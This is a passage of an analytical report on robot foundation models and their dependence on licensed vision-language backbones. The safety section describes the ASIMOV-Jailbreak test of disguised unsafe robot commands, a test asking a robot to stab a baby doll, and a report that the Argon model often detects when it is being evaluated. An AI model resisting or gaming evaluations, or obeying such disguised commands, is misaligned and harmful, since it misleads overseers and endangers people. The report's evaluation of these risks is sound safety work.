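For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots. All knew the smaller robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, under the same time limit and scoring as the model.

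| | Average progress through the task | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so the actual number of attempts must have differed slightly from the planned 30. With roughly 30 attempts, the margin of error on the human figure is about ±14 points, so one can conclude at most that the model and the operators performed similarly. The operators would also have improved with practice. Still, the model did more than replay the movements in its training data. People using the small robot tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 grasped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

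The world model's generated images significantly improved the folding. Ai and colleagues think the model could infer how a half-folded shirt should look in the new robot's grippers. Here a general image model supplied something the robot data lacked.

### The air fryer, and what counts as new

The company's most publicised example is a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that when the robot was simply told to do this, it completed only part of the task, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The developers then fine-tuned the high-level policy on those spoken instructions, without anyone steering the arms to teach it, and the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach.

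Press accounts differ on what raised a success rate from 5% to 95%. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, the researcher Lucy Shi says an early experiment improved by that much after the team spent half an hour refining how they explained the task. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives the same figures as the rates without and with human guidance. Exame was drawing on TechCrunch, so TechCrunch's version is probably right. If so, the improvement came from better wording rather than coaching.

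The company presents the air fryer task as a sign of compositional generalisation, meaning that the model combines separately learned skills to do something new. The company searched the training data for anything similar and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some material from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different arm. It called these episodes "quite different" from what its robot did.

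The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes that description. The DROID clip in the company's own video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is most of the sweet potato task with a different object. The model may therefore have adapted a close example and produced little new behavior.

Ai and colleagues concede part of this. They write that with a dataset so large and varied, it is hard to establish which tasks are unseen, because related skills may appear under another label or in the background of another job. They reply that compositional generalisation means recombining familiar pieces. For someone who wants a robot to do a new chore, they argue, it makes little practical difference whether the behaviour is wholly new or a remix.

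That is a fair answer about usefulness, but the air fryer test is still weak evidence of how far the model can go beyond its data, because a coach who supplies every step also does the planning. The shirt test is better evidence because the company knows which of its robots it used to collect laundry data, although folding itself was familiar to the model. In the paper, success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Exame notes that robotics has no widely accepted benchmarks and that the company measured π0.7 against its own earlier models, so outsiders cannot easily check the claims.

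The dispute bears on how much a robot maker needs its backbone. If π0.7 learned to use an air fryer from the DROID clip, the skill came from robot data, and a weaker VLM might have done as well. The company thinks the skill probably came from both robot recordings and web pretraining, but has not separated their effects. It did test the value of varied robot data, and found that removing the 20% of recordings with the greatest variety of tasks hurt performance on new tasks substantially more than removing a random 20%.

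### What a cut-off would take away

If Google and ByteDance stopped releasing weights, every π model would still work. Physical Intelligence has copies of Gemma 3 and BAGEL and could keep fine-tuning them, subject to their licences.

| Part of π0.7 | Who made it | If the company had to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone and high-level policy | Google (Gemma 3), then further trained | use another open VLM, or pretrain one |
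| World model | ByteDance (BAGEL), then further trained | use another image model, or run without drawings |
| Action expert | Physical Intelligence | already its own |
| FAST tokens and training recipe | Physical Intelligence | already its own |
| Robot recordings | Physical Intelligence, plus public datasets | mostly its own |

BAGEL is the easier of the two borrowed models to give up. The developers omitted its drawings from most training examples, so the VLA can work without them. The drawings made little difference on short new tasks such as scooping rice, but they mattered for folding on the UR5e arms and were essential when the developers told the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training it only on the reverse task.

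The VLA cannot do without a VLM in the same way. If open models became unavailable or too dated, the company would have to do the web-scale pretraining itself, which none of its published recipes covers. It could probably afford to train a model of this size. Exame reports that it has raised more than $1 billion, and *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) describes negotiations to raise at least another billion. But it would be spending investors' money on pretraining that it does not pay for now. A smaller robotics company might not be able to afford this. Under a joint project, the rules would also have to allow the training run. Whether they would depends on the run's size, which a later section discusses.

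The company would immediately lose the next improvement in backbones. The history of the π series suggests that this might hurt less than one would expect. Between π0 and π0.5, the robots went from practised tasks to cleaning kitchens and bedrooms they had never been in, on the same PaliGemma backbone. The Decoder reports that the company credits π0.7's advance to its training recipe rather than its architecture. This is the company's own judgement, and nobody has published a version of π0.7 with a better or worse VLM to test it.

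Speed also limits how much a stronger backbone could help. Driess and colleagues note that the most powerful VLMs have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes it hard to run them fast enough to control a robot. A company that already chooses small models for their reaction time would gain little from a licence to use a frontier model in the control loop.

Physical Intelligence is becoming a supplier to other developers. It has published the weights of π0 and π0.5, but outside developers can use its latest models only through its servers. They upload recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's machines and then run it over a network. After four days, one early user, the robot maker Almond, had its robot smoothing the edges of spacers used to build the same robot. The service is close to what RT-2's developers had hoped for, and it lets users adapt a model to new robots,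 which OpenVLA's developers could not do with RT-2-X. Some users had trouble with their network connections. Because users never hold the weights, they also depend on Physical Intelligence in a way that it does not depend on Google.

The best place to use a frontier model in a system like π0.7 is the high-level policy. It writes a new instruction only when the robot is ready for the next step, so it can tolerate delays that would be too long for controlling an arm. A robot maker could use a much larger model on someone else's servers for the high-level policy and run the small, fast control model itself.

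## Gemini Robotics: a frontier laboratory supplying robot makers

Google DeepMind already offers robot companies this split between a hosted planner and a faster control model. Because it both develops frontier models and decides which robot makers may use its robotics models, its Gemini Robotics family is the closest existing equivalent to a joint project that licenses backbones. The main difference is that Google supplies finished robot models and does not share the general models they are built on.

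### The models and who may use them

The family began in March 2025 with two models built on Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model at the time. Google DeepMind described Gemini Robotics as a VLA that added physical actions to Gemini's outputs, and Gemini Robotics-ER as a Gemini model with better spatial understanding. An embodied reasoning (ER) model is a VLM trained further on physical and spatial tasks. It plans and calls other software, while a VLA or another controller issues the motor commands.

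Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new VLA could transfer movements learned on one robot to another without a separate version for each. Mezha's *Нова модель Gemini Robotics 1.5 дозволить роботам "гуглити" інформацію в інтернеті* gives an example in which skills learned on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. ER 1.5 could look up local recycling rules on the web, plan how to sort a pile of rubbish and pass the steps to the VLA. An interim model released in April 2026 could read the needle on a pressure gauge, which Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, presented as a skill for robots that inspect industrial sites.

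Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models: a VLA, an ER model and a more efficient VLA that runs on the robot. In November the company replaced the main VLA with version 2.5. The table shows the newest model of each type.

| Model | Role | Built on | Who may use it | Where it runs |
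|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | plans, tracks progress, calls tools | Gemini 3.5 Flash | any developer | Google's servers |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | VLA for arms, hands and humanoids | not named on its product page | Google's robotics partners | cloud servers |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | efficient VLA | not named on its product page | trusted testers | on the robot |

The details come from Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), and its product pages *Gemini Robotics 2.5* and *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, states that version 2.5 runs in the cloud, which causes delays. Both current VLAs are probably derived from a Gemini model, as the first one was.

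On-Device 2 is for robots that have to work without a network connection. Parada reports that her team can adapt it to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. It is the only one of the three models whose weights leave Google's servers, so a later section covers how to protect them.

### How ER 2 directs a robot

A developer gives ER 2 a list of tools, such as a VLA that can grasp objects, a navigation program and Google Search. ER 2 receives live video, audio or text and responds by calling one of the tools with an instruction. The developer's software runs the tool while ER 2 monitors the video, and when a step is complete, ER 2 calls the next tool. In a demonstration with Boston Dynamics, ER 2 used the ready-made walking and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged robot, to fetch a bag of popcorn.

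Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a way to test the planner separately from the controller. They had ER 2 direct a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation and a human who steered the robot by remote control. A human operator rarely fumbles a grasp, so failures with the human in control are more likely to come from the planner. ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 in all three set-ups.

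The planner also has to know when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu tested this in two ways:

- **Progress:** ER 2 had to sort video frames into five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the bands were equally common.
- **Moment-finding:** ER 2 had to find the frame in which something important happened, such as the point at which to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and it missed the right moment by 0.96 seconds on average.

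Hansen and Xu write that much larger models are about as good at finding the moment but take four times as long. A planner can work with some delay, but one that takes several seconds to detect a full cup is not much use. Speed is presumably one reason Google built ER 2 on a Flash model, one of its smaller, faster models, rather than on its largest.

### A general model with extra training

Judging by its model card, ER 2 looks much more like a general assistant than a robot part. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens of text, images, video and audio at a time, and can return up to 64,000 tokens of text. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token, that output is about 48,000 words, while an instruction to a VLA might be five words long.

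Google trained ER 2 on the Gemini 3.5 training data plus datasets of embodied reasoning tasks. Its model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the architecture and known limitations. It also reports that ER 2 complies with Google's rules on harmful content about as well as 3.5 Flash does.

Neither the card nor the launch post gives scores for coding or science, so they don't show how much the extra training reduced the model's general ability. But the model needs a good deal of general ability to plan errands, search the web and call arbitrary software functions, and there is no sign in the card that Google tried to remove any.

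General models have also become good at the tasks ER models are built for. In July, Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models they compared on ERQA, a set of questions about physical and spatial problems. In October, Google tested a new general model, Gemini 4 Argon, on ERQA. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that it scored 87%, higher than every other frontier model. If that comparison included ER 2, a general model had overtaken the specialised one within three months.

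ER 2 is therefore better described as a general model with extra training, and a regulator should treat it as one. If a joint project exempted "robotics models" and identified them by product name, anyone with access to ER 2 might use it to write software. This hardly matters today, because the same person could use Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it would matter if the project had restricted models of that strength. Because the owner hosts ER 2, it can limit the damage by watching for requests unrelated to robotics and closing the accounts that send them.

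### Hands and whole bodies in version 2

Earlier Gemini Robotics models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Version 2 also controls the legs. In Parada's main example, someone tells Apptronik's Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Parada gives no success rate for this task and concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

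Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, explained why the robots are slow, in remarks reported by XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*. Rao said the robots stop to work out their next movement, while people work out theirs intuitively. Robots also learn much less efficiently than people, who can correct themselves after a single mistake.

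The text of the launch posts gives no success rates for handling objects either. The website gmagazine lists the following rates, which appear to be Google's own measurements.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | screwing a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | dustpan | 32% |
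| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | sorting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | general picking and placing | 74.2% |

XYZ reports a company figure of 92% for tasks such as unscrewing a light bulb, which seems to contradict the 36%. Both figures could be right, because removing a bulb doesn't require lining up the thread, and XYZ doesn't specify which hand or gripper the robot used. Both accounts describe ziplock bags as difficult.

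The table suggests that the difficulty lies in controlling the hands rather than in understanding the task. A model descended from Gemini can almost certainly recognize a ziplock bag and describe how one closes, but closing it requires precise control of 22 joints in each hand. A stronger backbone would not obviously help with that, just as it would not obviously have helped RT-2 with the rolling pen. The table does not show that grippers are better than hands, because the two robots performed different tasks.

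### Version 2.5 in the laboratory and the factory

Google DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions, depending on the task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are the company's own figures, and Infobae and UA.News report only the increases. The increases are presumably relative, so a 100% increase could mean going from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%.

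The company also tried the model on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots did kitting, taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placing them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), a reasoning model followed the workflow and the VLA controlled the arms and hands. When gaps appeared in a tray, the robot filled them without help.

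Google DeepMind calls this a pilot and reports a 96% success rate. The press accounts omit the number of attempts and whether a success means placing one bracket or filling a whole tray. If the rate is per bracket, the robot would fill a tray of ten without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66), though it may notice and correct some mistakes. Rao said that closing the remaining 4% would be hard. Parada added, in the same UA.News account, that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things.

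The pilot is good evidence that a hosted model can do useful factory work, but weak evidence that such work needs Gemini, because kitting is the same job all day with a limited set of parts. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved a lot in a few weeks of additional training and had kept most of that improvement when moved to the factory. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did no better than a far smaller network without a VLM, and nobody has published a similar comparison for the Mercedes-Benz job. The 200 laboratory tasks are a better test of the value of a general backbone, but Google compared its model on those tasks only with its own earlier models.

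### Argon as a builder of simulations

While developing version 2.5, Google also used Argon to make practice material. Someone films a real scene, and Argon turns the recording into a detailed simulated copy, often called a digital twin. It then generates thousands of simulated attempts at a task in that copy. The developers combine these with real demonstrations so the robot learns more quickly to handle new objects and scenes. Argon also examines videos of failed attempts and helps researchers work out what went wrong.

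Rao's post includes a small example of the same process. Spot had to throw soda cans into a bin that opens with a foot pedal, a task it had not learned. Argon built a working model of the bin in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and the new skill was practised there before being used on the real robot. Rao writes that Argon can also build simulations from video of a person working or from a sketch on paper.

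Building a simulated scene normally takes a skilled person a lot of time, so this could ease the data shortage considerably. Goldberg's objection that handling objects is hard to simulate still stands. Rao describes the simulations as physically calibrated, but the reports on version 2.5 do not separate Argon's contribution from the real data's. Google also still needed recordings from elsewhere. According to Infobae, the training included a Chinese dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation, which gave different robots a shared sense of touch.

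Here the robot can work without Argon's weights or any contact with Argon, but the developer depends on it to write simulation code and analyse video. A joint project would want to control general capabilities like these, and an exemption for specialised robot models would not cover the frontier model used to develop them. A robotics company that lost access to Argon would still have the robot models it had already trained, but new ones would take longer to make.

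### Terms of supply

Google's terms vary with the model. Any developer can use ER 2, but Google's model card bars its use in safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read strictly, this ban would exclude many of the jobs people want robots to do. Google also asks users to exercise discretion before using the model in production or in public.

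The VLAs are harder to get. Developers can join a waitlist, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*. Version 2.5 has gone to partners including Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, and Infobae reports that Google has announced neither a price nor a date for general access.

Partners may also supply data in return. *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up*, a newsletter item based on a report in Wired, describes an agreement under which data from Boston Dynamics' robots will help improve Google's models. Since robot data is scarce, this could be worth more to Google than a licence fee. Google's models would also improve with each such partner, and a robot maker that later wanted to switch suppliers would already have helped improve the models it was leaving.

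Parada wants Google to build an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot" (The Next Web, *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*). A company that Google turns away now has alternatives. ER 2 can pass its instructions to any VLA, so the company could rent ER 2 as a planner and use a controller such as π0, whose weights are public. It could also avoid Google's servers altogether by building on Gemma 3, the small open-weight Google model inside π0.7. If a joint project had a monopoly, its terms might be the only ones available for new models, and a waitlist or a ban on safety-critical work would then be much more serious.

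### Whether a safer robot needs a stronger model

A strong general model may be valuable to a robot maker partly because it makes robots safer. Some commands are dangerous only because of what the objects are. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news item based on one in Metro, describes tests by Robocurve. In one, a baguette lay beside a doll that stood for a baby, and the robot was told to stab the object that was not the bread. In another, the robot put a can of something flammable on a hob. Force limits and collision sensors would not prevent either action, because a robot makes the same movements to cut bread or put down a saucepan. The robot has to understand its instructions. On this view, a joint project that left robot makers with weak backbones would make their robots more dangerous.

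The most direct evidence comes from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public test that Google DeepMind released with version 2.5. A jailbreak is a request worded to get an AI system to do something it should refuse. The test uses unsafe robot commands disguised in this way and measures how often the supervising model resists them. The system did far better with Argon as the supervisor than with ER 2, but press reports give two different pairs of scores. The last column converts each pair into numbers of prompts, based on the test's total of 1,500 reported by UA.News.

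| Source | Argon | ER 2 | Implied failures in 1,500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% | about 8 against 270 |
| UA.News, from Ars Technica | 98.8% | 73.5% | 18 against about 398 |

Neither outlet explains how Google calculated its scores. The two pairs of scores may refer to different parts of the test, but this is a guess, and neither pair is settled. In both pairs, ER 2's failure rate is more than 20 times Argon's.

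It is less clear that Argon's general ability is the reason. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz considers Argon much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is newer than the model behind ER 2. He also rates its resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) as world class. If Google trained Argon specifically to resist manipulation, the same training might have helped a smaller model. A fair test would give a small and a large model identical safety training and compare them.

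There are other reasons to discount the scores. A supervisor that refused every command would score 100%, and the press accounts do not report how often Argon refused harmless ones. Mowshowitz notes that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to detect that it is being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on whether this affects its results. He also found that Google sometimes changed which older models and measures it used for comparison so that Argon came out ahead. Infobae points out that nobody outside the company has checked the ASIMOV-Jailbreak figures.

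An earlier test in the same series, ASIMOV-2.0, gives the argument some support. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, summarises the results of this test, which Google DeepMind researchers used to assess leading models on physical risks. Small models that could run on a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud, but no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much force it may use or how far it can reach. Models also identified danger better from written descriptions than from video. A stronger language model may therefore be very good at spotting a malicious request and still misjudge what the robot's arm is about to do.

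Extra training appears to help with some of this. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2, despite its Flash backbone, outperformed other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Version 2.5 adds a check on the robot's reasoning while it moves. According to Google figures reported by Infobae, the check raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. As far as the published accounts show, neither result required robot makers to have a larger general model.

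To act safely, a robot must see its surroundings clearly as well as understand them. In Robocurve's tests, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. Știrile ProTV does not name the models tested, so a better model might have handled the blurred images, or at least stopped. Google DeepMind's models are supposed to stop when a person enters the work area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". To stop a robot when someone enters, a factory can use a conventional sensor that cuts the power and needs no VLM.

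The safety argument is therefore strongest for judging commands before the robot acts on them. ASIMOV-Agentic, Google's newer safety test for planners, covers this job by measuring whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* objects that passing such a test does not certify a whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. A strong model could still be one useful safeguard among several.

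A robot can usually wait a second or two before acting on a command, so it could start moving only after a hosted model has approved the command. A joint project could provide this check without releasing any weights, and robot makers would have good reason to want it. A robot that works without a connection is harder to protect because it would have to check commands with a model small enough to run onboard, and the smaller models scored lower on ASIMOV-2.0.

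## Figure, NVIDIA and Chinese robot makers: who supplies the backbones, and on what licence

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025 and introduced its own robot model about two weeks later. The new model contained a vision-language model that anyone could download. Many other robot makers in the United States and China also build on open weights, and the licence determines what they may do with those weights.

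### Why Figure left OpenAI

The partnership dates from February 2024, when Figure raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It aimed to improve audiovisual perception and voice output, according to heise online's *Intelligent humanoid robots*. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, announced on 4 February 2025 that the partnership had ended.

Adcock has given several reasons for dropping Figure's partnership with OpenAI. He told TechCrunch that Figure could not outsource its AI for the same reason it could not outsource its hardware, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025). He also thought that language models were getting smarter but becoming a commodity. ForkLog reports that he thought OpenAI did not focus enough on physical machines. In an interview written up in Sourcery's *Brett Adcock,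 CEO of Figure*, he worried that an outside laboratory working on Figure's central system would see how the company was solving robotics.

All of this is Adcock's own account, and he has exaggerated before. In February 2025 he claimed that a "fleet" of Figure's robots was already at work for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot had only practised handling parts during the factory's off-hours.

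### Helix's two speeds

Figure's *Helix*, published on 20 February 2025, describes a VLA made of two networks. The slower one, System 2, is an open-weight VLM with 7 billion parameters, which Figure does not name. Seven to nine times a second, it processes the scene and compresses the information relevant to the task into a single list of numbers. The faster one, System 1, has 80 million parameters and uses the latest list and new camera images to set the positions of the upper body 200 times a second.

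When someone told the robot to "pick up the desert item", the VLM had to match this phrase to a toy cactus. System 1 then had to move the nearer hand to the toy and grasp it.

Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of teleoperated demonstrations. Afterwards, a separate VLM watched each clip and wrote the instruction a person would have had to give to get that behaviour. Errors in the movements changed the weights of System 2 (the VLM) as well as System 1, an arrangement that Physical Intelligence later blamed for damaging π0's understanding of language. On a working robot, System 1 always acts on slightly old information from System 2, so Figure built the same lag into the training.

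Both networks run on two low-power processors inside the robot, so Helix needs no connection to outside servers. About 99% of its parameters came from the downloaded VLM, which Figure then trained further. Figure produced the training recipe and the demonstrations itself, and ForkLog's description of the company's new AI as developed entirely in-house was true only of those parts.

Figure could easily leave a frontier supplier because a modest VLM was enough and it could download one. But the switch is a poor test of a sudden cut-off. Figure chose the date and probably had a replacement nearly ready, since it can hardly have recorded 500 hours of demonstrations and trained Helix in 16 days. Nobody has published a comparison of the robots' vision or speech before and after the switch. Figure also replaced one general model with another, which might not be possible if a joint project controlled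 all such models.

### Figure without a VLM

Figure has since moved away from borrowed backbones, although the next version of its model kept the VLM. That version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026), adds a third network of 10 million parameters that controls balance 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network in simulation to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The robot could then walk around a kitchen while emptying and reloading a dishwasher, a four-minute job, but Figure had collected its training data in the places where the robot would work.

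Helix 2.5, announced on 17 September 2026, is not built on a VLM. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure started from random weights and pretrained the model on Index, its own dataset of human behaviour. It then fine-tuned three versions, for tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, and tested them in 30 homes not used in training. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the models. As a control, Figure trained an identical network on the same task data without pretraining it on Index.

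PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the number of successes for each task. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without a person stepping in.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
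| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The result supports Generalist's claim that large-scale pretraining on human activity can replace pretraining on the web. It does not show that Index is better than a VLM, because the control had no pretraining. Figure did find that Helix 2.5 matched an older Helix 02 controller with half as much task data, even though the older model had the advantage of being trained where Figure tested it. But the two models differ in more than their starting weights. Each version of Helix 2.5 also had only one fixed task, so these tests could not show whether it could distinguish a desert item from other toys.

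*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that competitors were unimpressed. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics pointed to the 183 failures. His company's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, but that test counted each garment separately, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row. If Figure's robot was equally likely to succeed with every towel, a 62% success rate for four towels corresponds to about 89% for one. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoids, argued that the results prove learning by imitation does not generalise. That goes too far, since the robot had some success in each of the 30 homes. But the results are Figure's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them.

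Figure expects more data to help. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting movements fell predictably with each doubling. Lower prediction error on recordings does not guarantee that robots will finish more jobs. Index reportedly grows by 35 minutes of human experience every second. If that is right, it gains about 2,100 years of recordings a year, and at that rate Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years would close in under half a century.

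Few companies could follow this route, and a free backbone is much cheaper for other robot makers. 极客公园 puts Figure's valuation at $39 billion and its initial commitment for computing power at $3.5 billion.

### GR00T and why NVIDIA gives it away

NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used to train AI, also publishes robot models called GR00T. *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced the first, an open model for humanoids. Like Helix, it has two parts. A VLM interprets the camera images and the instruction, and a diffusion transformer generates the movements from noise, much as π0's action expert does. GR00T N1 was trained on a combination of robot recordings, videos of people and synthetic data, according to Shinde's *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics* (2026).

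NVIDIA has changed the backbone several times since. N1 used Eagle-2, a small NVIDIA VLM, and N1.5 used its successor, Eagle 2.5. Versions 1.6 and 1.7 moved to NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason family, which it trains for physical reasoning. NVIDIA made Cosmos-Reason2, the backbone of N1.7, by further training Qwen3-VL, a VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American robot maker that builds on N1.7 therefore depends partly on pretraining done in China.

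NVIDIA had more success with a frozen backbone than Physical Intelligence, whose robot failed every time in its frozen-backbone experiment. NVIDIA kept N1.5's VLM frozen throughout robot training, and the robot followed instructions better than with N1. NVIDIA had first tuned the VLM to locate objects and understand physical scenes, which probably made its internal representations more useful for control. A joint project might therefore be able to supply a frozen backbone if it first prepared the model for robotics. For N1.6, though, NVIDIA unfroze the VLM's top four layers again.

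Because the weights are public, outsiders can improve the model without asking NVIDIA. *SACQ* (Lee and Han, 2026) stores most of N1.7's weights with far fewer bits, choosing each layer's precision by how much it affects the final movement. This cut the model's memory from 5.7 GB to 1.2 GB, small enough for very modest hardware, while its success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, fell only from 94.1% to 93.9%.

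NVIDIA presumably gives GR00T away because it sells the products developers need to use it. A company that adopts the model has to fine-tune it, run simulations and put a computer in each robot, and NVIDIA has products for all three. A robot maker can become a large customer. Figure's computing deal, for example, could eventually cover 100,000 NVIDIA processors. NVIDIA would lose some of this business if a joint project stopped the supply of new backbones, so it has a commercial reason to keep robot makers supplied.

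The next generation of robot models may need a different kind of backbone. In March 2026 NVIDIA previewed GR00T N2, based on a research model called DreamZero that predicts video and movements together. DreamZero was built from Wan, an open video-generation model that also comes from Alibaba. A rule written only for language models or VLMs could miss a video backbone like Wan.

### Chinese robot models

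Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in February 2026. The model has 4.7 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them from Qwen3-VL. Xiaomi first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on robot movements together with ordinary image-and-text data. It then froze Qwen3-VL and trained a diffusion transformer to generate the movements. This method resembles knowledge insulation, except that the two stages run one after the other.

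Unitree, which sells low-priced humanoids and robot dogs, took a similar approach a month earlier with UnifoLM-VLA-0. Unitree built the model on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and reports using about 340 hours of real-robot data. That is a small fraction of Physical Intelligence's collection, so Unitree relied more heavily on the VLM's pretraining.

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot uses InternVL2.5 rather than Qwen as the backbone for GO-1 (March 2025). InternVL2.5 is a VLM of about 2 billion parameters from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A planning network between the VLM and the action expert predicts abstract descriptions of movement, which AgiBot could learn from videos of people as well as from robots. The next section covers GigaBrain, whose developers compared three backbones.

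These companies do not need an American supplier. If a joint project went ahead without China, their backbones would keep improving, and anyone abroad could download them unless the law forbade it.

### What the licences allow

The table covers the backbones that the robot models above use most, and newer versions with different licence terms. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Backbone | Developer and country | Size | Licence | Main restrictions | Can the licensor end the right to use it? |
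|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, Gemma 3 | Google, US | 3; 4 to 27 with image input | Gemma Terms of Use | list of prohibited uses, which also binds derived models | yes, for a breach |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | up to 31 | Apache 2.0 | notices only | no |
| Llama 2 | Meta, US | 7 to 70 | Llama 2 Community License | list of prohibited uses; companies with over 700 million monthly users must ask Meta | yes, for a breach or some lawsuits |
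| Llama 3.2 Vision | Meta, US | 11 and 90 | Llama 3.2 Community License | as above, and no rights for companies based in the EU | yes, for a breach or some lawsuits |
| Qwen2.5-VL, smallest | Alibaba, China | 3 | Qwen Research License | non-commercial use only | yes, for a breach |
| Qwen2.5-VL, middle | Alibaba, China | 7 | Apache 2.0 | notices only | no |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba, China | 2 to 235 | Apache 2.0 | notices only | no |
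| Cosmos-Reason2 | NVIDIA, US | 2 and 8 | NVIDIA Open Model License | users may not remove safety guardrails without similar replacements | yes, on several grounds |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to use, change and sell the work. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses the patent rights granted by the licence. But the licence does not let Alibaba withdraw Qwen3-VL from a robot maker if relations between two governments worsen.

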